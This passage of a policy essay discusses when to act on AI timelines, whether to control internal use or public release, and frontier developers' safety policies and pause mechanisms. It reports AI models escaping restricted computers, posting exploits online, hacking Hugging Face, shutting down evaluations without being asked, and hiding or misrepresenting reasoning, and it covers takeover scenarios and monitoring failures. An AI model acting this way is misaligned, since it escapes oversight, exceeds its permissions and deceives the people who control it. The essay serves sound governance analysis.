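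On these figures, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. If Levin's multiplier of three covers only the reduction in risk, correcting for this difference lowers it to about two. The early case in the example would then have about 55% of the value instead of 64%. This weakens the argument for early scenarios but doesn't overturn it. The correction is also uncertain, since Taylor and MacAskill describe many of their inputs as "illegible guesses" and say that on another day they might have ranked 2027 highest.

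More importantly, Forethought argues that leverage depends on who is acting and what they want to achieve. It accepts that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject probably do most good by planning for early arrival. This may not be true of funders, because few projects could use tens of billions of dollars well at short notice. The effective altruism community, which pays for much of this work, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that pace, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

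Forethought also considers work that improves the future without affecting the risk of takeover, such as preventing coups that use AI. This work helps only if humanity avoids a takeover, which the group thinks is more likely if AI arrives late, so it tentatively recommends planning for AI to arrive around 2045. If leverage for such work were the reverse of Levin's (a third, one and three, from the earliest case to the latest), the late case would have 64% of the value. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to this counterargument, but doubts both that so much of the work should have this aim and that its leverage is higher later.

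People also disagree about which timelines to prioritize because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* surveys the considerations on both sides. If you think catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the remaining danger comes from AI arriving unusually early, so it makes sense to focus on those scenarios. If you think catastrophe is very likely, it may be unavoidable when AI arrives early, and your best chance of preventing it is in scenarios where AI takes longer. Both conclusions assume that effort makes the most difference when the outcome could go either way. Two people who agree on every forecast of AI progress could therefore still choose different interventions.

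Delaney also favours early scenarios because switching from a short plan to a long one is easier than the reverse. Late scenarios have points in their favour too, since many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence later, and some work has to happen in sequence. Delaney leans slightly towards early scenarios and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one sees a 30% chance that AI will have arrived.

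In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that experts disagree so much about when transformative AI will arrive that everyone should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing one. His own 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. A new book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, which reduces the book's expected value by only 20%. He acknowledges that neglectedness makes immediate work more valuable, sometimes by more than this. If work has three times as much leverage in the scenarios where AI arrives within those five years, the reduction is 43%.

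That figure falls within the range Ord gave in a later interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). He said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good. Few interventions, however, can be expected to do ten times as much good.

Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who work on AI safety may already be betting on it too heavily. A commenter on the Forum copy disagreed, saying that too few people work on slowing AI down and that much research on other problems rests on an unstated assumption that there will be time to use the results. Levin doubts that the field's current allocation of effort is far from what his weights imply. Ord concedes that it is hard to know how people divide their effort, and Delaney would like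 somebody to find out. Without that information, people who agreed on the multipliers still couldn't tell where the next unit of effort should go.

### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a more general form of the problem in 1980. While a technology is young, people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that in 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. The pollution is now obvious, but cars are hard to change because so much else depends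 on them.

The dilemma is worse if the key decisions about AI come before visible economic change. People normally learn about a technology's harms once it is widely used, which in this case would be too late to influence those decisions. Instead, they would have to learn from tests and from what happens inside frontier developers.

Governments have still often coped with the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of regulation, finds that they did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as a new factory emitting a known pollutant. They also did well with risks from research itself, and with nuclear power and aviation, where competent organisations run a limited number of facilities and can build in several layers of protection. They struggled when the cause of harm was new, when it depended on how people behaved, or when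 the technology was broad and hard to define.

Frontier AI has some features from each list. Control is easier because there are few developers and much of the danger arises in research. But nobody has experience of a misaligned model helping to build its successor, and a general-purpose model is about as broad as a technology can be. The comparison suggests that governments could control AI development early if they knew what to require, but that knowing this is the harder part.

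### Acting too early

People who act early may aim at the wrong thing. In 2014, Ord called this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. A researcher could spend ten years on one approach to AI safety, then learn that another problem was more urgent or that somebody else would have solved this one anyway. Ord thought specific research might be less than a tenth as valuable if done early rather than late, while recruiting people or correcting the field's direction could be ten times as valuable if done early.

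In 2014 the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and Ord advised spending the next decade mainly on building capacity, before more specific research. That decade ended in 2024, so on his original reasoning the case for putting off direct work is now much weaker. His warning that details are hard to predict still applies. Language models like today's did not exist nine years before he wrote *Broad Timelines*, and he suggests that other companies may lead by 2035.

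Rules can go out of date for the same reason, and some may do harm. Ord thinks US export controls on advanced chips could backfire by 2035, because they will have given China 13 years of extra reason to build its own chip industry. The officials who drafted them considered this but were more concerned with the near term. Such a rule has positive leverage early and negative leverage late. If leverage in the late case of the example were –1 instead of a third, the total value would fall from 1.4 to 1.0. The rule would still be worth having, but it would be wise to review it before the late case arrived.

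Campaigners also use up political support when they ask for something too soon. Delaney says that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen have a reason to plan for later governments. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence, but accepts that one could provoke a backlash. A moratorium could also let computing power accumulate and leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race once it was lifted.

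Warnings that don't come true on time can discredit the people who gave them. Cotton-Barratt noted that somebody who prepares for a 1% chance will look foolish in most of the other 99% of cases, even if preparing was right. Ord worried that this would happen to *AI 2027*, since many newspapers had reported its illustrative scenario as a firm prediction. A Forum commenter argued that the scenario should have used a date between 2028 and 2030. A co-author replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. Another commenter defended the early date, arguing that people should hear about a serious danger even if it is less than 50% likely to come so soon. Giving a range of dates reduces this risk, but a range is harder to remember and report.

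### Waiting too long

Regulators usually let a technology spread and then clean up after it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how millions of dirty cars went on the road before anyone cleaned them up. By then, companies and customers had an interest in keeping things as they were, but regulators gradually caught up. According to the article, this approach succeeds only where the environment can absorb the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. A point of no return in AI development would be irreversible by definition, so regulators could not catch up after it.

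Waiting also works only if warnings arrive in time. Ord told Wiblin that AI research might speed up enough to fit five years of progress into one. Society could then miss the smaller accidents that would otherwise have led it to regulate. In *Broad Timelines* he argues that nobody is likely to know when transformative AI will arrive until it is nearly here, and that governments that wait to find out will have only the bluntest responses left. He compares them to a mayor who is told the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because it probably won't.

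Some tasks can't be done faster by adding people at the end. Ord's 2014 essay gives the example of a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. He was unsure how far this limit applies to research. The limit clearly applies to a law that needs a bill, a vote, a new agency and trained inspectors.

Genus and Stirling add that, in Collingridge's account, competition between firms or countries reduces the number of options and makes those involved less critical of the path they are on. If so, a race between frontier developers could make control harder well before the technology is widespread.

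Waiting has some advantages. Ord thinks the United States and China are more likely to agree not to build superintelligence once their leaders can see the danger in existing systems. Mass unemployment could also make slowing AI down popular with voters. But these advantages depend on the decisions still being open when the danger or the unemployment appears. They are good reasons to have ambitious proposals ready for the middle and late cases, but they don't justify doing nothing about the early one.

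Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo at little expense. Croy objected that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some ability to predict the harm, which Collingridge had ruled out. With AI, people can at least predict where correction will fail, such as when model weights are stolen or an untrustworthy model helps build its successor. It makes sense to accept a higher risk of acting too early on decisions about these cases than on decisions about a public release that the developer can withdraw. Legislators can usually repeal a mistaken rule, although rules also gain defenders over time.

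### Work that keeps its value

Some work is useful no matter when the key decisions are made. In a 2014 essay, Ord includes building up money, political influence and committed supporters, because people can direct these resources to whatever problem proves most important. But the resources have to be available before the decisions are made. If the decisions come early, someone who spends the next three years gaining influence gets nothing from it unless they can use some of it along the way.

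Greenblatt expects work that assumes AI will arrive early to transfer well if it arrives later, and thinks work that assumes a late arrival tends to transfer less well if AI comes early. Forethought partly agrees, since a research community that forms around urgent problems can move on to others, but adds that some long-term work can't be put off without loss. The argument for transfer also doesn't cover everything people do because they expect AI soon, since a company may use that expectation to justify racing.

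Delaney sorts interventions by how soon they produce results. Policy and governance work inside AI developers can matter even if AI arrives very soon. Work on US government policy matters on nearly any timeline. Work on Chinese domestic policy or the policies of middle powers matters more if AI takes longer to arrive, as does building a career or a movement. On this basis, US policy is the safest choice for someone with no view on when AI will arrive, but it includes both an official's request for information next week and a law that takes years.

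Long research projects may lose less value than they seem to when timelines are short. Nesov, in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that even a very incomplete research agenda could be useful, because people could ask AI systems to continue it once those systems can do research. This works only if the systems are trustworthy enough to do safety research and developers give them time to do it. The argument is also hard to extend to institutions. An AI system could finish drafting a treaty, but governments would still have to negotiate it, ratify it and check that others were complying.

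A government or a large funder should fund several kinds of work at once. Ord recommends that individuals specialise, so that people who can achieve something now keep doing it while others work on institutions that take a decade to build. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models mathematically how a single funder should divide its spending each year between research and influence. A legislature has less freedom, because it may get only one serious chance in several years to pass a law on a subject. It can put measures with different lead times in the same law, so that some apply within weeks and others apply once an agency is ready to enforce them.

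## Controlling internal use or controlling public release

Developers and governments have usually applied their rules for AI models at public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) noted that many frontier safety policies, and much of the testing by outside evaluators, concentrated on the period just before release. Carmakers and drug companies also test their products before selling them, because most of the danger is to the customer. But a powerful AI model can harm people outside the company before it has any customers.

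### Harm before release

METR argued that thieves could copy a model's weights and employees could use the model for their own purposes. A model with goals its developer never intended could also sabotage research, copy itself to outside computers or recruit human helpers, perhaps while still in training. Any of this might happen before a release test.

Stopping staff from using a dangerous model ends the danger from its use, but the weights are still worth stealing, so even a check before internal use comes late for preventing theft. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities and secure their systems before training it, and at the very least to test it before making it widely available to staff. It still thought tests before public release were necessary, because they can stop outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or to learn how to make weapons of mass destruction.

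In April 2025, Stix and colleagues, most of them at the testing group Apollo Research, explained why internal use might be riskier than use by customers. Staff may work with a version that has weaker safeguards and permission to change code and run commands on company systems. They may also discover its abilities by using it, before anyone has tested it systematically. If a model doing AI research secretly pursues its own goals, it could alter its successor's training, hide copies of itself and gain more access with each generation. Stix and colleagues also warned that a company whose research sped up in secret could gain enormous power before outsiders noticed, and that a small group inside it might even use the models to stage a coup.

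In 2025 these were mostly predictions. Since then, Anthropic has recorded "a few dozen significant incidents" during internal use of Mythos Preview. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a restricted computer and contact the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Another early version published internal technical material against an employee's wishes. When a researcher asked a third to stop one evaluation, it also shut down everyone else's similar evaluations.

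Anthropic concluded that these models were taking reckless shortcuts, not pursuing hidden goals, and that the risk had been manageable. None of the models obtained its own weights. But two of the incidents reached the public internet before Anthropic announced the model.

Anthropic's 24-hour review before internal deployment missed this behaviour for reasons that would affect other early checks too. The worst actions were rare and tended to occur in long working sessions, which automated tests imitate badly. Anthropic had also restricted the model to a small group during the review, so testers could try it in fewer settings than the whole staff later did. A short review can catch blatant problems, but developers also need to widen internal access gradually and monitor what happens.

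In a more serious failure, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test of their cybersecurity skills, according to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. OpenAI discovered only afterwards that models in training had for months had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The models were unreleased, so no check at release could have prevented this attack on another company.

### The argument against delaying release alone

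*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay that the AI Futures Project published around late June 2026, argues that release checks may do harm. Its author tentatively recommends that nobody delay a public release without also slowing development and internal deployment.

The argument starts from a simplified picture of how an AI takeover would happen. A developer uses a model internally to build a more capable one, then releases the new model. If the new model is inclined to take over and able to, it does. Otherwise, the developer uses it for research and the cycle repeats.

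In this scenario the catastrophe follows a model's release, but the decision to control is the earlier one, when the developer hands its research to the model that will build the released one. The new model's goals depend on those of the model that built it. Once a misaligned model has fully automated AI research, its successor may be able to behave well in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to withhold it, or escape. Rivalry between companies or countries would add to the pressure to release it, and thieves might steal it and release it themselves.

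In the scenario *AI 2027*, the chance to intervene passes years before the catastrophe. A system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders are deferring to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills everyone in 2030.

This shows only that a release check may come too late. The argument that such a check does harm depends on the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. If a developer postpones release and continues its research, the gap grows. A few people then have much stronger AI than everybody else, and politicians and voters form their views from outdated models. Outside researchers can't study the best models or use them for safety work. The essay's author thinks giving access to selected partners provides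 only a small part of the benefits of public release, because people learn what a model can do once a great many of them use it.

A fixed delay also matters more when research is faster. The public got its first Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimated, they now improve about as much in 15 weeks as they used to in 28.

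The first half of the argument is stronger for future models than for those of 2026, since no developer has yet fully automated its research. A commenter on the essay guessed that takeover is much more likely to come from a model in internal use than from a released one. If so, a check done at the time of release could come after the takeover.

The claim that delaying public release leaves society less informed is harder to accept in full. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but published a great deal about it, and eight weeks later President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. Anthropic had been working with several parts of the government on that policy. Officials could evidently learn enough to act without a public release, so publishing test results makes a gap between internal use and public release less harmful. Publishing results would not help with the concentration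 of power, because the public still couldn't use the model.

### Reasons to delay release anyway

*Beware delaying public deployment* also gives the case against its own recommendation, which is that public release gives criminals and terrorists access to the model. In its author's view, the risk of a catastrophe from current Mythos-level models is quite low, but once models could make a catastrophe appreciably more likely, delay would probably reduce the short-term danger.

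Attackers probably have a larger advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, but a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous biology requests without depriving defenders of much. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both start by finding flaws, so refusals obstruct defenders too. A developer could instead give its best models to defenders and release only much weaker ones to the public. That would be expensive and require discipline, and if a much stronger model eventually came out, society would be less prepared for it than if public models had improved steadily. The author is unsure whether delaying public release would reduce misuse at all over one to five years.

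Rivals could also use a released model for their own AI research, or train their models on its outputs (distillation). This would bring advanced AI closer and narrow the leading developer's advantage. The author calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, but guesses that the benefits of release outweigh it. Developers might reduce this drawback by blocking requests for help with frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do.

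Finally, delaying releases might make it easier to delay internal deployment or development later. The author finds this very plausible and asks only that people who support release delays for this reason admit it, at least to themselves. This reason also provides a test for such measures, which is whether the 2026 restrictions affected anything besides release.

### What the 2026 restrictions restricted

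Anthropic restricted only outside access to Mythos Preview, and its own staff kept using the model for research. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners at the launch on 7 April and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by 2 June, when Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join.

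This is fairly good evidence that delay can help defenders, because they found those flaws before attackers could buy access to the model. The essay argues that Mythos should still have been released soon after training, but it mainly considers global catastrophes. Somebody who also cares about ordinary cyberattacks on hospitals and banks could reasonably disagree.

The government's measure against Fable 5 was much blunter. Anthropic had released Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later, on 12 June, the company received the export-control order, which barred every foreign national from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the ban covered people in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check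 customers' nationality immediately, so it cut off every customer.

The order therefore restricted internal use only for foreign nationals. As Anthropic described it, a US citizen on its staff could still use the model to build its successor, while a foreign colleague could not use it even to study its safety. According to the essay, the order may have delayed some internal deployment but did not delay development. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* calls the order's breadth unprecedented and notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

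The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. The argument for intervening was serious. As the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out, Anthropic considered the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public, so Fable would be dangerous too if people could easily defeat its safeguards.

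In this case the danger seems to have been small. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including rivals' models already on sale, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also reports that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Customers got Fable back on 1 July, after nineteen days, with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

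The US government intervened before OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had done so with an American AI company. Officials hoped to find threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

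On 26 June, OpenAI gave around 20 government-approved companies access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The talks may therefore have improved the released product. But the restriction applied to who outside OpenAI could use the model, and officials had already been seeing previews for a month.

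OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making such a process permanent because it would keep the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The executive order had called for something similar, though, with voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release. A month of testing would widen the gap between internal use and public release only if it started after the developer was otherwise ready to release the model. Officials could avoid most of the delay by testing while the developer was still doing its own checks.

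None of these measures prevented a developer from using its model to build the next one, so in that respect they were not yet a step towards slower development as of July.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

By November, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether the best models should be released at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and very hard to control in internal tests. Researchers had seen the most advanced ones hide their reasoning or misrepresent it. One proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use, perhaps while selling products built with them. Other people wanted the companies to stop training new models.

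Keeping a model internal would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would do little about the danger that alarmed these employees, because a model that a company can't contain in a test is already dangerous inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

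Anthropic had already intervened at an earlier step that summer, when it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one incident, Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions.

A company that withholds a model for safety reasons can still use it in research to stay ahead of competitors, which is the commercial motive Stix and colleagues described. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive led the company to withhold the model, but they could ask whether it has also restricted its own use.

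### Which check for which risk

The risks begin at different times, and this largely determines what a release check can do about them.

| Risk | When it begins | What a check at release can do |
|---|---|---|
| Customers use the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons | Release | Prevent or reduce it |
| Rivals use the model for research or train on its outputs | Release | Delay or reduce it |
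| Thieves steal the weights | Training | Almost nothing |
| Employees misuse the model | Internal deployment | Almost nothing |
| The model causes damage during tests or internal work | Training or internal deployment | Stop it from recurring among customers |
| A misaligned model shapes its successor | Use in AI research | Almost nothing for that successor |
| The developer gains too much power over everyone else | As the internal-public gap grows | Make it worse, if development continues |

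A release check can still influence earlier decisions. A developer that expects to fail the check and lose months of sales has a reason to test earlier and train more carefully. This works only while the developer intends to sell the model. If it can earn more by using the model internally, strict release rules give it another reason not to release. The AI Futures essay raises the same concern about making developers liable for harm, because internal deployment may cause no direct harm that anyone could sue over.

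Release checks would be more valuable if the claim about early decisions were false. If AI changes the world mainly through gradual adoption, most of the harm will come from widespread use, and officials will be able to correct many mistakes, as they did with Fable. If the claim is true, a release check comes too late to affect the developer's decision to use a model for research.

Checks before internal use are worth having in both cases, because theft and incidents like the attack on Hugging Face don't depend on when the economy changes. These checks can also start quickly. Anthropic introduced its 24-hour review without waiting for a law, although what the review missed suggests that a day is too short. The essay proposes a further step for models that can nearly automate AI research. Companies would release them before using them for that research, which would amount to a waiting period.

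California, New York and the EU now all expect AI companies to report on the risks of using their models internally, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. But when the US government restricted particular models in June 2026, it focused on who could access them and left developers free to use them for AI research.

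## Company rules, boards and employees

Frontier developers themselves set most of the limits on how they use their own models for AI research. They do this mainly through frontier safety policies, which are published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. In principle, the company describes a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, lists the safeguards it needs before going further, and gives a named person or body the power to stop work if those safeguards aren't ready.

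The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* follows this pattern. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of danger until it has reduced the risk sufficiently. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

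On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, and it kept many Astra training and evaluation jobs paused until they could run under its strictest security. The policy therefore changed how OpenAI developed a model as well as how it sold one. But the delay was short, and Astra was on sale by 11 September. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

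### The threshold for accelerated research

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has a threshold for AI research itself. Anthropic would cross it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also cross it if AI progress showed "dramatic acceleration", for which two conditions must both hold:

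- Anthropic sees or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as the best pace it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.
- The automation of research, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

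Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold combined gain. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic also warns that making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the pace.

This is the definition that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet". Based on METR's findings, Cotra thinks it already has. The wording helps her case, since Anthropic only has to expect a doubling and AI's role only has to be plausible. But METR's range of estimates included figures below two, and the earlier trend it used for comparison may not have been Anthropic's fastest. If a late gain from reasoning training caused much of the speedup, there would also be less reason to expect further acceleration.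 Careful readers could disagree about whether Anthropic meets the definition, but only Anthropic's reading has any effect, because the company decides when it has met it.

### What crossing it requires

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the strictest measures are among the recommendations. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither hackers backed by a major government nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause one on their own, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems may have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards unless other developers do too.

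Anthropic's own plans include ambitious research on security, systematic alignment assessments, and logs of all critical development work. The company would use AI to search these logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. These plans are mostly goals against which Anthropic will publicly grade itself.

The firmest new duty is an outside review. If a risk report covers a model beyond the threshold, and Anthropic has redacted too much for the public to judge the report's conclusions, at least one independent reviewer must see the almost unredacted text and publish an opinion. Anthropic had already chosen to have METR review the August risk report in this way, though it was not required to.

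The policy requires a delay in only two situations, and both depend on rivals. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. Because the race is so close, it will rarely have clear evidence of a lasting lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them and delay its own work until it does. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its executives.

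The timing is also a weakness. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff can use the model for research in the meantime. If the danger is that an untrustworthy model will shape its successor, a report published a month later may help people look for the damage but can't prevent it.

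### Pledges and pauses

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. One executive said it made no sense to keep such promises "if competitors are blazing ahead".

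Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and it did introduce the regular risk reports. It also had a serious argument for dropping the pledge. If careful developers pause and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. But Anthropic dropped the pledge in anticipation of this situation, which it admits in the policy "has not yet arisen".

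The new policy, which dropped the stricter rule, took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic gave its staff Mythos Preview. The model's early behaviour had worried Anthropic enough to hold a special review. The timing doesn't prove that the policy change and the release were connected.

Anthropic has since revised the accelerated-research threshold twice, in April and July. The July revision covers the case where AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might then continue without accelerating. That is a reasonable way to define runaway progress, but it means that a company could hand most of its research to AI and remain below the threshold as long as something else, such as a shortage of computing power, held progress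 back. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Bad definitions need correcting, but Anthropic was correcting this one as it approached the threshold.

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped work several times that year. Immediately after its models attacked Hugging Face, it paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet through tools. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. It also introduced a rule giving safety, security and research staff 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the job.

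The new system failed a month later. On 20 September, an internal model meant to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's filters and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

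OpenAI had prepared a safety case for this work, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks were acceptable. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the argument "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

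While the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour. The September failure supports that caution. Even a clearly documented assumption can be false, so somebody needs to test it.

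The rules OpenAI published on 18 November directly address what went wrong. Frontier training now runs without internet access, and the job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has got online anyway (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). EconoTimes adds that OpenAI now monitors every internal use involving tools. OpenAI also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. The review before internal use matters most for the early decisions.

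OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system for stopping research jobs. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also stops the models if it breaks down. This would have saved hours in September. But a person or an automatic rule must first decide to stop the job, so the system can't help if nobody recognises the danger or if executives prefer to continue.

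These pauses show that a developer can act within hours when it wants to. OpenAI's clearest reasons for stopping were attacks and escapes that had already happened, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume. A model that quietly gave its successor bad goals might never cause such an incident.

### Who inside can change a decision

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives signed for Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

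1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

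The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. The accord's text leaves room to turn the measures into law later.

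The internal audit team could be the most useful of these additions. OpenAI's monitoring worked in September but its automatic shutdown didn't, and a team dedicated to testing the controls might have found the fault beforehand. Auditors can also report to the board without going through the managers whose work they check. But auditors normally assess whether controls work as intended. If a company intends to let a model run most of its research, they could find every control in order without questioning that decision.

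Nor does the accord name a capability at which work must stop, or a person who must stop it. Those powers depend on each company's own rules:

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve risk assessments and the development or deployment plans that depend on them | They also propose changes to the policy |
| Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board | Must approve a risk report if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models | Otherwise they receive the report after the executives have approved it |
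| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards | Leadership can reject the advice |
| The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit | Can halt a release | Release comes after internal use |
| OpenAI staff who receive serious alerts | Should pause a job if they can't rule out a breach within 30 minutes | They need an alert and a working way to stop the job |
| Ordinary staff at Anthropic | Read risk reports and report breaches of the policy | They cannot block a decision |

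Executives make most of the early decisions, and boards are better placed to question them afterwards. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the safety policy but only has to consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can order an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewer, which gives it real influence over what outsiders learn. It has no general veto over how the company uses its models internally.

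Boards also face commercial pressure, because a director who votes to delay a model puts some investment at risk. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its listing until it could make safety decisions confidently, although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

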